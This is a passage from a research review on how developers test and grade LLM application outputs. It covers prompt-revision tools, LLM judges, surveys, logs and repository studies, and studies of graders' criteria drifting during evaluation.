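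Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure into a change to the prompt and new test cases. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should discuss only finance. The tool uses an LLM to invent inputs that the current prompt may handle badly, such as a question about managing a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses to answer because the question mentions employment. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, in their own words or by choosing one of two suggestions. The tool then generates three similar questions so the developer can see whether the reason applies more widely. It then proposes a new line for the prompt and runs the revised prompt on every case collected so far. An LLM judge marks the new replies, and the developer can overrule it.

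In the experiment, 16 university students wrote prompts for moderating a campus forum and restaurant reviews. The prompts had to allow criticism but block personal attacks and slurs. Each student spent up to ten minutes with the tool and up to ten with a simpler version, in which they had to think of test cases and revisions themselves. After each task, they labelled 20 real posts as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared these labels with the decisions a model made using the student's prompt.

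| | With the tool | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the student's labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Test cases per student | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Prompt versions saved | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Students who put examples in the prompt | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.024). It probably didn't come from extra revisions, since students saved about as many either way. The simpler version lacked several features at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. In simulations with artificial users who followed fixed rules, one round of the full process raised accuracy from 40% to 50%. Leaving out the reasons and the similar cases reduced the gain to about three points, which is some evidence that including them helped.

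The students labelled the posts only after working on the prompt, so the tool may have changed what they wanted as well as how well the prompt expressed it. If such criteria drift occurred, part of the improvement came from the students' labels moving closer to the model's decisions, though this would not make the tool worse.

Because the students in the experiment could change only the prompt, they avoided the hardest part of the results-actionability gap, which is working out whether a search step or a setting is at fault. The task was also a yes-or-no moderation decision, yet one student still struggled to mark borderline cases as correct or incorrect. Lee and Kahng think the process would work for summaries and creative writing, but say these would probably need richer feedback than two labels.

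### Whether people will have to go on reading outputs

Researchers disagree about why teams still rely so much on reading outputs. Before ChatGPT existed, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text generation and surveyed 61, most of them academics, for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022). According to van der Maden and colleagues, 71% trusted manual inspection over automated approaches, and 77% evaluated mainly to report results in academic papers, not to guide product decisions.

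Van der Maden and colleagues present this earlier work as treating manual reading as a phase that will end when better metrics arrive. They argue that reading is a necessary adaptation to LLMs and that researchers should support it instead of trying to replace it. The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The phrase "in-between phase", which van der Maden and colleagues quote, referred to people using every automatic metric they could find, and Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude by calling for better qualitative methods. Whether manual reading is temporary is still a real question.

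Van der Maden and colleagues give four reasons for thinking it is necessary:

- Companies adapt a general-purpose model to a specific product, so general benchmarks reveal little about how well it will do.
- Outputs vary, and users can reasonably disagree about which are good.
- Familiar metrics don't show what to do next.
- New evaluation tools take too long to learn.

The last reason is temporary, since tools can become easier to use. The third may be too, if tools get better at tracing faults. The first is a reason to build tests for each product, and those tests could be automated. Only the second gives people a lasting role, because no metric can determine whether the telephone company should write its summaries for technicians or for managers.

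The interviews can't settle the question, because under either view teams would have been reading a lot of outputs in early 2025. Only three of the 19 participants were using LLM judges, so few could compare a good automatic grader with their own reading. Researchers found a lot of manual work in 2022, at Microsoft in 2024 and again in 2025, but they studied different kinds of people each time, and LLM judges were new for much of that period. Participants' opinions don't settle it either, since some thought their vibe checks were indispensable and one called the team's methods "not at all scientific".

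In the interviews, teams read outputs to discover what to measure, then read or tested more outputs to measure it. The educational researcher's quality markers and the complaint about the patronising chatbot both came from someone reacting to an output. A metric probably could not have replaced that step, because nobody knew yet what it should detect. Once a team has a clear criterion, an LLM judge might apply it as well as a person, but the interviews contain almost no evidence either way.

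Pan and colleagues asked builders of deployed agents how they evaluated them. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used LLM judges. Three quarters of those who used LLM judges also used people. The researchers suggest that people may remain involved as a deliberate part of good design. But the 74% includes people who approve an agent's action before it takes effect, such as an engineer who carries out a repair the agent has recommended. A company might want that approval even if its evaluation was very good.

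How much a team reads is also a poor measure of how much it needs to read. The university team observed by Szymanski and colleagues regarded expert judgement as the ideal. But reading whole conversations and justifying a rating for each relevant criterion was slow, and the experts found it tedious. The developers therefore took over the grading, although nobody had shown that expert reading was no longer needed. The developers also used an LLM judge, adjusting its prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

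The developers then used the judge's scores to decide what to improve, so they had at least partly closed the results-actionability gap. They also considered dropping any criterion on which most scores were perfect, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. Dropping such a criterion is reasonable when choosing a model but risky afterwards. For example, almost every call summary should pass "contains no personal data", but the company still needs to know when one fails.

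A team could test whether its product still needs human readers by letting a judge grade every output while people keep reading a random sample of those it passes. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed already do roughly this: their judges send outputs they are unsure about to experts, who also check a random share of the outputs the judges graded confidently. If experts kept finding kinds of fault that no existing criterion covered, even after the judge had become reliable on the existing criteria, that would be much better evidence for van der Maden and colleagues' view than another round of interviews.

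## Surveys, logs and repositories as a check on what developers say

The interviews depend on what a few dozen people remembered and chose to mention. Surveys reach more people, and logs, code repositories and public posts record what developers did or wrote without a researcher asking.

Two of these sources cover what practitioners discuss in public. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions from OpenAI's developer forum. *Themes of Building LLM-based Applications for Production* (Mailach, Simon and colleagues, 2024) analysed YouTube videos in which practitioners describe their work. The table also lists two surveys, a set of logs from IBM and a study of code repositories.

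| Source | Sample | Unit | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 182 survey respondents working on LLM features, published 2024 | Respondents | All work at one company |
| Pan and colleagues | Builders of 86 deployed agents, 2025 | Agents | Many builders skipped questions |
| *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* | 57 prompting sessions, August to September 2023 | 1,523 edits | No reasons for the edits |
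| Tafreshipour and colleagues | 243 repositories, up to August 2024 | 1,262 changed prompts | Only saved versions |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,364 forum questions, up to June 2024 | Questions | Only work that caused trouble |
| Mailach and colleagues | 189 videos, 2022 to 2024 | Videos that touch on a topic | Only what speakers will say in public |

### How many people check outputs by hand

In the Microsoft survey by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents reported spending manual effort on testing. Ad hoc choice of metrics was a problem for 46.5%, and a lack of proper or consistent evaluation mechanisms for 36.3%. The paper gives a short description of each challenge but not the exact question, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

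Van der Maden and colleagues misread these percentages when they write that Microsoft's teams "spend 76.6% of effort on manual testing" and that "only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms". The 76.6% is a share of respondents, not of their effort. If every respondent spent one hour of a 40-hour week reading outputs, the survey figure would be 100% but the share of effort would be 2.5%. The second statement is the reverse of the finding, because the 36.3% are the respondents who reported a problem.

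The survey supports what the interviews found about manual checking. Its results on evaluation as a whole are less negative, since only about a third of respondents complained that proper mechanisms were missing or inconsistent. Microsoft may be better off than most companies because it has built evaluation tools that its product teams share.

The figures from Pan and colleagues also suggest that manual checking is common, but they are less precise because they come from only 31 answers. If the 31 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 86% for the share who used people and 35% to 68% for LLM judges. Fixed rules were less common, at 42%. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most.

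The surveys found LLM judges to be more common than the interviews did. Only three of van der Maden's 19 participants were using them in 2025, whereas 50.6% of Microsoft's respondents had tried them by 2024. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if half of all practitioners used judges, a random sample of 19 would contain three or fewer users about 0.2% of the time. The difference probably comes from who took part. Van der Maden's participants included designers and marketers, and many had no dedicated evaluation infrastructure, while Microsoft had built frameworks for setting up judges.

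Many people used LLM judges without fully trusting them. In the Microsoft survey, 65.6% reported that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable and often needed several attempts, yet 47.3% had tried judges and found them at least somewhat useful. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 12.9% held both views, which is reasonable because a judge that makes mistakes can still reduce the number of outputs a person has to read. Some teams had people review the judge's results. Others used judges where ordinary code would have been better, for example to check the syntax of generated code.

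Another reason Microsoft's developers used judges was that privacy rules prevented them from reading customers' conversations. About a quarter of respondents had used an LLM to assess outputs in production without revealing private data. One team showed users the judge's rating and asked for their own. The developers received both scores but not the text. If the scores differed, they knew something was wrong with the prompt or the judge but couldn't read the output to find out what.

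### What people do between one prompt and the next

IBM's logs give some indication of how carefully people read outputs, which surveys can't show. For *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman collected three weeks of prompts from 1,712 users of an internal tool. They split each user's history into sessions at breaks of at least 20 minutes.

They wanted sessions with a lot of revision, so they considered only those with at least 20 prompts, at least 75% of which were worded differently from the one before. They drew 100 of these sessions at random, then dropped any that weren't in English or in which the user was trying out unrelated sample prompts. They labelled the edits in the remaining 57 sessions by hand.

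The median session lasted 39 minutes, and the median time between submitting one prompt and the next was 32 seconds. In that time the model had to reply, and the user had to read the output, decide what to change and type the edit. At 240 words a minute, reading 128 words would take all 32 seconds. Some outputs, such as the category of a message, were probably much shorter. But users can't have examined many long outputs closely, which fits the quick trial and error that developers describe in interviews.

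Most edits were small. Desmond and Brachman scored the similarity of successive prompts from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and most pairs scored between 0.7 and 1. For example, adding a 100-character instruction to a 400-character prompt gives a score of about 0.89.

Users edited the context most often, followed by the task instructions and then labels such as "Question:". The researchers were surprised that context came first, but they counted the input as context, along with examples and background documents. At the telephone company, replacing one call transcript with another would count as a context edit even though the prompt template stayed the same. The tool also inflated the count by adding each reply to the end of the prompt, so continuing a conversation registered as adding context. Users often refined their instructions on one input and then tried others to see whether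 the instructions still worked, which is better testing practice than the novices with the cooking chatbot showed.

Repositories contain prompt templates but not most of the inputs, and developers change the instructions in these templates most often. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that 60% of changes to specific parts of a prompt concerned detailed instructions and constraints, while 8% concerned examples. Only two of the 942 changes altered the main task, so developers seem to decide on the task early and then keep adjusting how the model should do it.

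In IBM's logs, 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. The rate was 8–9% for context, task instructions and output format, but 25% for output length and 40% for instructions about what to do when the model doesn't know the answer. The 40% figure may be based on few edits, because users seldom changed this part of the prompt. Such edits plausibly do fail often, though, since the *Herding AI Cats* team also had difficulty with these instructions.

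Desmond and Brachman suggest that users may have undone edits because they had forgotten earlier results or were unsure what would help. Some may instead have been deliberately comparing two versions, which would look the same in the logs. Liang and colleagues observed developers doing this by switching back and forth between outputs.

Users changed one thing at a time in most edits and more than one in 22%, which is more careful than the shotgun debugging some interviewees described. In about one edit in five, they also changed a setting, most often the choice of model.

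The logs can't show whether developers run the same prompt several times before judging it. In the median session, about 90% of requests followed an edit, so few could have been repeats. But the researchers had excluded every session in which more than a quarter of the prompts were unedited, so anyone who routinely ran each prompt five times would not appear in the sample.

### Prompts that grow and reasons that go missing

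Developers say that prompts grow as they add fixes, and repository histories support this. Tafreshipour and colleagues searched the histories of 1,568 fairly popular Python projects and found changed prompts in 243 of them. They counted 440 additions and 129 removals.

In IBM's logs the ratio was only 1.9 to one, with 479 additions and 258 removals. The two teams labelled edits differently, so the comparison is rough. But the direction of the gap is consistent with developers trying many additions and deleting the unsuccessful ones before saving the prompt. Neither ratio measures changes in prompt length, since one removal can delete more text than ten additions put in. Many prompts also stay short. About half of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had prompts of under 500 tokens, though some exceeded 10,000.

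Part of a prompt's text may come from a model. Only two of Liang's 20 interviewees had used a model to help write prompts in 2024. In Pan's survey a year later, 45% of the 53 builders who answered drafted their prompts by hand with help from an LLM, and 34% wrote them entirely by hand. Another 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. The two studies asked about different kinds of application, but Liang's interviews are probably out of date on this point.

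Repositories also confirm that developers rarely record why they changed a prompt. Programmers attach a short note, called a commit message, to each set of changes they save. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commit messages that accompanied prompt changes, and only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt at all. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts", and the other 62 (6.7% of the total) gave some detail about what had changed or why. Some developers may have explained their changes in a discussion thread or a code comment, but these counts still strongly support the accounts of interviewees who couldn't work out why a line was in a prompt.

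The 62 detailed messages are less useful for checking what causes prompt changes. Three mentioned adapting to a different model, although several interviewees had seen a model change break their prompts. Developers may have recorded many repairs after model changes under messages like "Tweak prompts", so the low number is weak evidence that these repairs are rare.

The study also found that 59.7% of the commits that changed prompts added features and only 18.9% fixed bugs. This seems to conflict with interviews in which bad outputs led to most edits. The interviews are better evidence of why developers edit prompts, because the researchers had an LLM classify the commits, following an approach for which they cite an accuracy of 51%. Developers also often repair a prompt in a playground before saving it for the first time, so the repository has no record of those repairs.

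### Whether saved edits work

Eight of Liang's interviewees said that their fixes didn't always work. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check this directly by running old and new prompts from 101 projects whose commit messages mentioned a prompt change. Only seven projects had suitable test cases or example inputs. The edit had the intended effect in four of them. In two others, one of which involved adding few-shot examples, the output stayed the same. In the last, the output changed in a way the developer hadn't asked for.

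Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 84%. The lack of tests in the other 94 projects is more informative, and it agrees with Hasan and colleagues' finding that prompts rarely appear in tests. However, some prompts couldn't be rebuilt because they depended on a database or a user's input, and developers may have kept test data private.

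Interviewees also said that new instructions could conflict with old ones. Tafreshipour and colleagues used an LLM to look for changes that made a prompt inconsistent, and confirmed 15 of the 205 it flagged. One prompt contained the instruction that chapters should be "a meaningful length and not short" and later "Keep it short!" Another contained instructions to write code in chunks of 150 lines and then to write the next 400.

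The researchers found new contradictions in 15 of 1,262 changed prompts, or 1.2%. If each change carries that risk, a developer who makes 50 changes has a 45% chance of introducing at least one contradiction. The true rate may also be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the changes the LLM had flagged. Instructions can also interfere with each other without being contradictory.

### What developers raise when nobody asks

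Developers talk about evaluation when interviewers ask about it, but they rarely raise it on OpenAI's forum, where they choose the subject. Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of the forum's questions into categories, none of which was for judging outputs. Questions about the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, made up 22.9% of the sample. Questions about prompts made up 3.4%, and questions about testing plugins and custom chatbots made up 0.9%.

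The researchers also sorted 356 issues from the GitHub projects of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 44.7% were about the API. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024), which covers the OpenAI forum and the programming site Stack Overflow, also found that API usage and error handling got a lot of attention.

Many forum questions about bad outputs appear under other category names. The API category includes "faults", which make up 8.7% of all questions and are mostly complaints about unsatisfactory replies. Other complaints are under "integration with custom applications". One developer had built a chatbot that answered questions from a list of schools and their curricula. When a user asked about a particular student's curriculum, the bot picked a school at random and said the student went there. The developer found that the bot correctly declined to answer when it couldn't see the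 earlier conversation, and asked the forum why. Removing one part of the input and checking the answer again is the kind of tracing that many product teams found difficult.

Forums are also better suited to questions a stranger can answer, such as what an error code means, than to questions that depend on context, such as whether a call summary is good for the people who will read it. Chen and colleagues found few questions about advanced prompting techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, and inferred that developers seldom use them. But developers could equally be using them without trouble. Likewise, the lack of questions about evaluation doesn't show that developers find it easy or that they neglect it.

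Evaluation is much more prominent in practitioners' talks. Mailach and colleagues transcribed 189 videos, totaling 92 hours, and divided the text into passages of up to about 225 words. They used software to group the passages by topic, then checked and merged the groups by hand. Evaluation came up in 50 videos (28.1%), prompt engineering in 41 (23.0%), and checking outputs before users see them in 11 (6.2%). These percentages, which are the paper's own, correspond to a total of 178 videos, perhaps because the remaining 11 of the 189 contained no passage on any of the final topics.

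The gap between 28.1% and 0.9% exaggerates the difference between talks and forum posts. A forum question is usually about one problem, while the average video lasted 29 minutes and contained about 22 passages, any one of which could get the video counted as discussing evaluation. But the software left 1,843 of the 4,100 passages unsorted, so it may have missed some discussions of evaluation.

Speakers made several of the same points as interviewees. One called public benchmarks almost useless for anyone building an application, much as an engineer in van der Maden's study had. Others said human evaluation was the best available method but too expensive to use at scale. The speakers chose to talk about evaluation, which suggests that the concern about it didn't arise merely because interviewers asked.

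However, some speakers had a commercial reason to raise it. The researchers excluded videos that introduced a tool, but several of the videos they quote came from the channels of companies such as Arize AI and Weights & Biases, which sell software for monitoring and evaluating models.

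## Watching developers grade outputs: criteria that change during grading

Surveys and logs show that many developers judge outputs by reading them, but contain little about what developers think as they judge. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners think aloud as they graded outputs. All nine had built LLM applications for a company or product, and they included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants.

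During the sessions, participants' ideas of a good output changed as they graded, which is called criteria drift. A team that uses a person's grades to test an LLM judge usually assumes the person applied one standard throughout. If the standard changed, some of the grades no longer represent what the person wants.

### A session with EvalGen

Participants evaluated an application that used GPT-3.5-Turbo to process 100 tweets. Its prompt told the model to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet, not counting hashtags, and to describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of assertions for the outputs. Three changed the prompt first, and one of these changed the task to sentiment analysis.

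Everyone began by skimming the 100 outputs to see whether they looked reasonable. They then opened EvalGen, which lets users start by asking GPT-4 to suggest criteria based on the prompt, writing their own criteria, or grading at least five outputs. Six participants asked for suggestions immediately, and one wrote a criterion and then asked for more. The other two, P4 and P9, graded five to ten outputs, marked two to four of them bad, and then asked for suggestions.

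Participants usually deleted some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. For each criterion, EvalGen had GPT-4 write several candidate assertions, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, participants graded outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Some stopped after ten grades, while others continued for up to ten minutes.

Participants graded each output as a whole, which saved time but made grading harder. Three struggled to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time.

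For each criterion, EvalGen then picked the candidate assertion that best matched the participant's grades, and showed a report card on how well the chosen set agreed with those grades. Participants studied the report card for a few minutes, ran the assertions on all 100 outputs and looked through the results. Three of the nine went back to revise their criteria and repeat the process. More than half said they would have liked more time to revise their assertions further.

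Eight participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. P4 said the suggestions helped with "writer's block". But P9, who had graded first, found rules that weren't in the prompt and doubted that anyone could have worked them all out from the prompt alone. P2, who had started with suggestions, regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

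At the end, participants rated their agreement with "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 to 7. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues say the main reason for low confidence was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria. The ratings alone give little support for this. Five participants sounded unsure while grading, and three of them gave a 5. The four who didn't sound unsure gave 6, 4, 3 and 3.

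### New criteria and new meanings for old ones

Criteria drift took two forms. In the first, a person saw a new kind of fault and wanted to add a criterion for it, as the telephone company's manager did when a vague summary left out the cause of a complaint. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria this way, but they couldn't do so in EvalGen until they had finished the current round.

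In the second form, a person kept a criterion but changed what counted as meeting it. P2 and P8 each had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, such as "Nike" rather than "shoes". At first they marked an output bad if any entity was not a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. An output with two proper nouns out of three entities would have changed from bad to good.

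Shankar and colleagues list the same five participants for both forms of criteria drift. They also describe a sixth, P7, rethinking a criterion about hashtags, so at least six of the nine participants probably experienced some drift.

P7 noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag such as "#Nike", while others listed "Nike" without the symbol. P7 wasn't sure whether the second kind was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." P5 didn't want Nike extracted at all if it appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag, whereas P9 wanted it extracted without the symbol.

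P5 and P9 both had a criterion against hashtags, and EvalGen gave them the same assertion, code that searched the output for the "#" character. It agreed with P9's grades but not with P5's. More grading wouldn't have helped P5, because all the candidate assertions misread the criterion in the same way. This example is mostly a disagreement between two people rather than drift, but Shankar and colleagues say it can also be seen as drift because P5 arrived at a stricter meaning of the criterion only after grading several outputs.

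Some participants went back and changed earlier grades when their criteria changed. But P8 twice marked an output bad without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Such grades lead EvalGen to favour assertions that reject outputs P8 would accept.

Leaving the old grades unchanged also causes problems. Suppose the telephone company's manager grades 20 summaries and, after the first ten, adopts a new standard that would reverse three of those ten grades. An assertion that applied the new standard perfectly would agree with only 17 of the 20 grades, or 85%, and the developer might waste time trying to improve it.

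### Three explanations for a changed criterion

Suppose the manager starts with the criterion "Reports every promise the agent made". Many summaries leave out small promises, such as an offer to email a link. After grading a dozen, the manager changes the criterion to "Reports every promise that affects the outcome of the call". There are at least three possible explanations:

- Grading revealed a standard the manager already had. The manager never cared about emailed links but wrote "every promise" without thinking of them.
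- Grading helped the manager form a standard. The manager had no view about small promises until a summary raised the question.
- Grading bent the standard towards what the model produces. The manager did want every promise reported, but got used to summaries that left some out.

If either of the first two explanations is right, the new criterion is better than the old one and the team should use it. If the third is right, the team's definition of good work now includes the model's weakness, so the team may stop trying to fix it.

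To help tell them apart, a researcher could ask the manager about small promises before any grading, and later show the manager summaries from a more thorough model.

| Explanation | Manager's answer before grading | Manager's view after seeing more thorough summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Small promises don't matter | Still doesn't require them |
| Formed | Unsure, or gives different answers on different days | Keeps the standard formed during grading |
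| Bent | Summaries should report them | Requires them again |

The tests aren't perfect, because a thorough summary could also give the manager a new reason to care about small promises. The EvalGen study included neither test, so its data can only make some explanations more plausible than others in particular cases.

The proper-noun case fits all three explanations. P2 and P8 may have bent the criterion to fit the model's outputs, since relaxing it let more of them pass. They may also have been willing to tolerate one ordinary noun all along. Or they may have been correcting a rule the tool had proposed, since all nine participants used GPT-4's suggestions.

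P7's uncertainty about hashtags looks more like a standard being formed, since P7 could not say whether "Nike" was acceptable even after noticing the problem. P5's case is harder to explain as bending, because P5 settled on a stricter meaning than the code used. New criteria prompted by new faults are also poor evidence of bending, because they usually make more outputs fail. Grading may have revealed criteria the developer already held, or the developer may have formed them in response to the faults. P9 might have immediately recognised the rules missing from the prompt if shown a list of them, or might have had no opinion.

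### Whether criteria ever settle

The task may have made criteria drift look more common than it is in ordinary work. The researchers supplied the task, and most participants had probably never thought about what they wanted from a tool that finds entities in tweets. A developer who has worked on a product for a year should have more settled views. But real products have users with conflicting needs, so their developers may have more criteria to discover.

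EvalGen also influenced what participants saw by alternating between outputs that were likely to be bad, based on its draft assertions, and outputs that looked safe. Participants therefore probably saw faults sooner than they would have in a random sample. This would have led them to new criteria faster, though the faults were real.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Some participants might have revised their criteria even if they had only thought about them for 40 minutes and graded nothing. A second group that did this would have shown how much of the change came from grading.

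A later study makes it less likely that the tweet task alone caused the criteria to change. For *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of LLM evaluation try to improve a model's scores. Each spent 25 minutes on one of four tasks: prioritising patients, marking essays, judging whether products were relevant or screening job applicants. They too found criteria gradually as they read outputs, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" But this study also used short sessions and supplied tasks, had no comparison group, and shared three authors with the EvalGen study.

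Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had graded for an hour or two, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they were grading, and new outputs will keep arriving.

Shankar and colleagues compare graders to judges in court, who never finish defining some legal concepts because new cases keep raising new questions. In a 1964 obscenity case, US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it". One participant said much the same about bad outputs. The paper cites the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued that such a judgement can be reasonable even if it is subjective, and that judges should be willing to give the best answer they can and keep thinking.

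This argument is about what would happen in longer sessions, which the study didn't measure. The court analogy is also imperfect, because the telephone company's calls are much more alike than the open-ended range of disputes that courts hear. Many of those disputes reach court because the existing rules don't settle them.

New criteria should become rarer if the application and its inputs stay the same. A fault that affects 2% of outputs probably won't appear in a random sample of ten, but it almost certainly will in a sample of 500. Most participants in the EvalGen study stopped long before reaching 500, so it isn't surprising that they were still finding new faults.

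The argument is stronger when the application changes, because a new model or prompt can produce faults nobody has seen before, and a new product can bring in different kinds of calls. A team would therefore need to recheck its criteria after a major change, even if they had once been stable. Graders could also keep reinterpreting old criteria after new faults have become rare, because each borderline case gives them another chance to change what they accept.

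### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

A better way to study how criteria change is to record them before people see any outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) did this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users. Five of the lay users had received nutrition advice, and the other five had had help with learning.

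Each person worked through three scenarios in their field. The scenarios included giving dietary advice to a woman with Crohn's disease and giving a hint to a student partway through an equation. Participants read the prompt and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and refined their criteria or added new ones. The researchers also had five LLMs write criteria in the same two stages.

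The table gives the average number of criteria per person or model across the three scenarios, calculated by adding up the paper's averages for each topic. The last two columns count only criteria about whether an answer was understandable and how it was laid out. The "after" figures count criteria that were added or refined, so a lower number doesn't mean anyone abandoned their earlier ones.

| Who wrote the criteria | All, before | All, after | Readability and layout, before | Readability and layout, after |
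|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| LLMs, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Lay users, mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| LLMs, mathematics | 25.8 | 17.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All the participants wrote or refined many criteria after seeing the answers. The experts' attention also shifted. The dietitians began with professional requirements, such as limits on added sugar, and wrote nothing about readability. After reading the answers, they wrote more than five criteria each on readability and layout. They surely wanted patients to get clear advice all along, so most of these new criteria probably reflected a standard they had taken for granted until they saw answers that were hard or easy to read.

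Participants added many of the new criteria in response to specific faults in the outputs. After a model recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that the answer should not include them. A professional would have objected to these diets if asked in advance, but nobody can list every bad diet a model might suggest. A teacher who read a long explanation of the discriminant, part of the formula for solving quadratic equations, added a criterion that the answer should not describe what the discriminant does.

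Other criteria came from features of the models' answers. After one answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that an answer should state "right away" whether the product was ideal. Experts also added criteria for bullet points and an encouraging tone after seeing answers that had them. The criteria of experts, lay users and LLMs became more alike at this stage because all three were describing the same answers.

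Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this change is genuine criteria drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers shown. They compare such reactions to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. For example, a criterion that requires bullet points because one good answer used them might fail an equally good answer written in paragraphs.

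The study can't show whether the answers revealed standards participants already had or shaped those standards, because everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each scenario. People with similar standards would notice similar things in the answers, and people without firm standards would copy similar things from them. Showing half the dietitians a different set of answers would have helped. Much the same criteria in both halves would have meant that the dietitians mostly had those standards already, while a preference in each half for the features of its own set would have meant that the answers shaped their standards.

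The researchers also asked everyone to refine or add criteria in the second stage, which encouraged change. The study had no comparison group that revised its criteria without seeing answers. With five people in each group, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but the dietitians' shift from no readability criteria to more than five each is large enough to take seriously.

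Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the team has the resources, review outputs afterwards. This would at least record what the experts wanted before a model's outputs influenced them. At the telephone company, a manager who later relaxes "every promise" could check the original wording to decide whether the change was an improvement or a concession. The researchers did not test whether criteria written this way lead to better evaluations.

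### Teachers' rubrics and concept evolution

Teachers have long had the same problem. A teacher may write a rubric that gives two points for the correct method, then find that 20 students used a method the rubric doesn't mention. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on Gradescope, a system for grading handwritten work, to show that instructors often update their rubrics as they discover common errors. Szymanski and colleagues cite the usual advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work, so that the first few papers don't influence the standard.

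Graders can write criteria before they start and still change them along the way. A teacher, for example, can write a rubric first, revise it during marking and then re-mark the earlier papers. Teachers can finish re-marking because they have a finite pile of papers. A developer whose application produces 10,000 summaries a day can't regrade them all, but could regrade the hundred or so that the team uses to test its assertions.

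Ten years before the EvalGen study, *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) described a similar problem among people who label data to train a classifier, for example by marking web pages as about travel or not. The paper used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of the category. A labeller may begin with a clear idea of a travel page, then find a page about luggage and have to decide whether it counts.

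In a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi reported that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They gave the same label 81.7% of the time, changing an average of about 37 labels each.

People also change labels through carelessness, so the researchers tested whether the changes were symmetrical. Random slips should turn about as many "yes" labels into "no" as the reverse. If an expert changed 37 labels, for example, random slips would produce a split at least as uneven as 27 to 10 only about 1% of the time. For six of the nine experts, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other.

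This is stronger evidence of a changed standard than the EvalGen sessions provide, because the items were the same both times and the test allowed for random slips. But it doesn't show that labelling caused the change, since the experts might have settled on a rule in the first session and forgotten it four weeks later.

Kulesza and colleagues addressed this by letting people postpone difficult decisions. In Amershi's example of finding pages about cats, a labeller can put posters of cats in one group and lions in another, name each group, and later move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat". People who used the system revised their labels more and labelled more consistently. A developer could do the same with call summaries, collecting those that omit a small promise and grading them together once the team has decided whether small promises matter.

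Grouping can't resolve a disagreement like the one between P5 and P9. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out that incomplete instructions lead paid labellers to interpret a category in different ways, and quality checks can then reject honest work. A team that treated P5's grades as mistakes because they differed from P9's would be rejecting honest judgments in much the same way.

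### Separating drift from inconsistency

People often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice, even if their criteria haven't changed. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks, compared with the 18% of labels that changed in the study of concept evolution. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows that a high rate of changed labels isn't enough to establish drift. A researcher also has to check whether the changes go in a particular direction.

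*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of annoying phrasing in research papers, checked whether annotators labeled consistently by hiding repeated items among new ones. Two annotators each judged 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other did so for 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, as one would expect if the changes were random.

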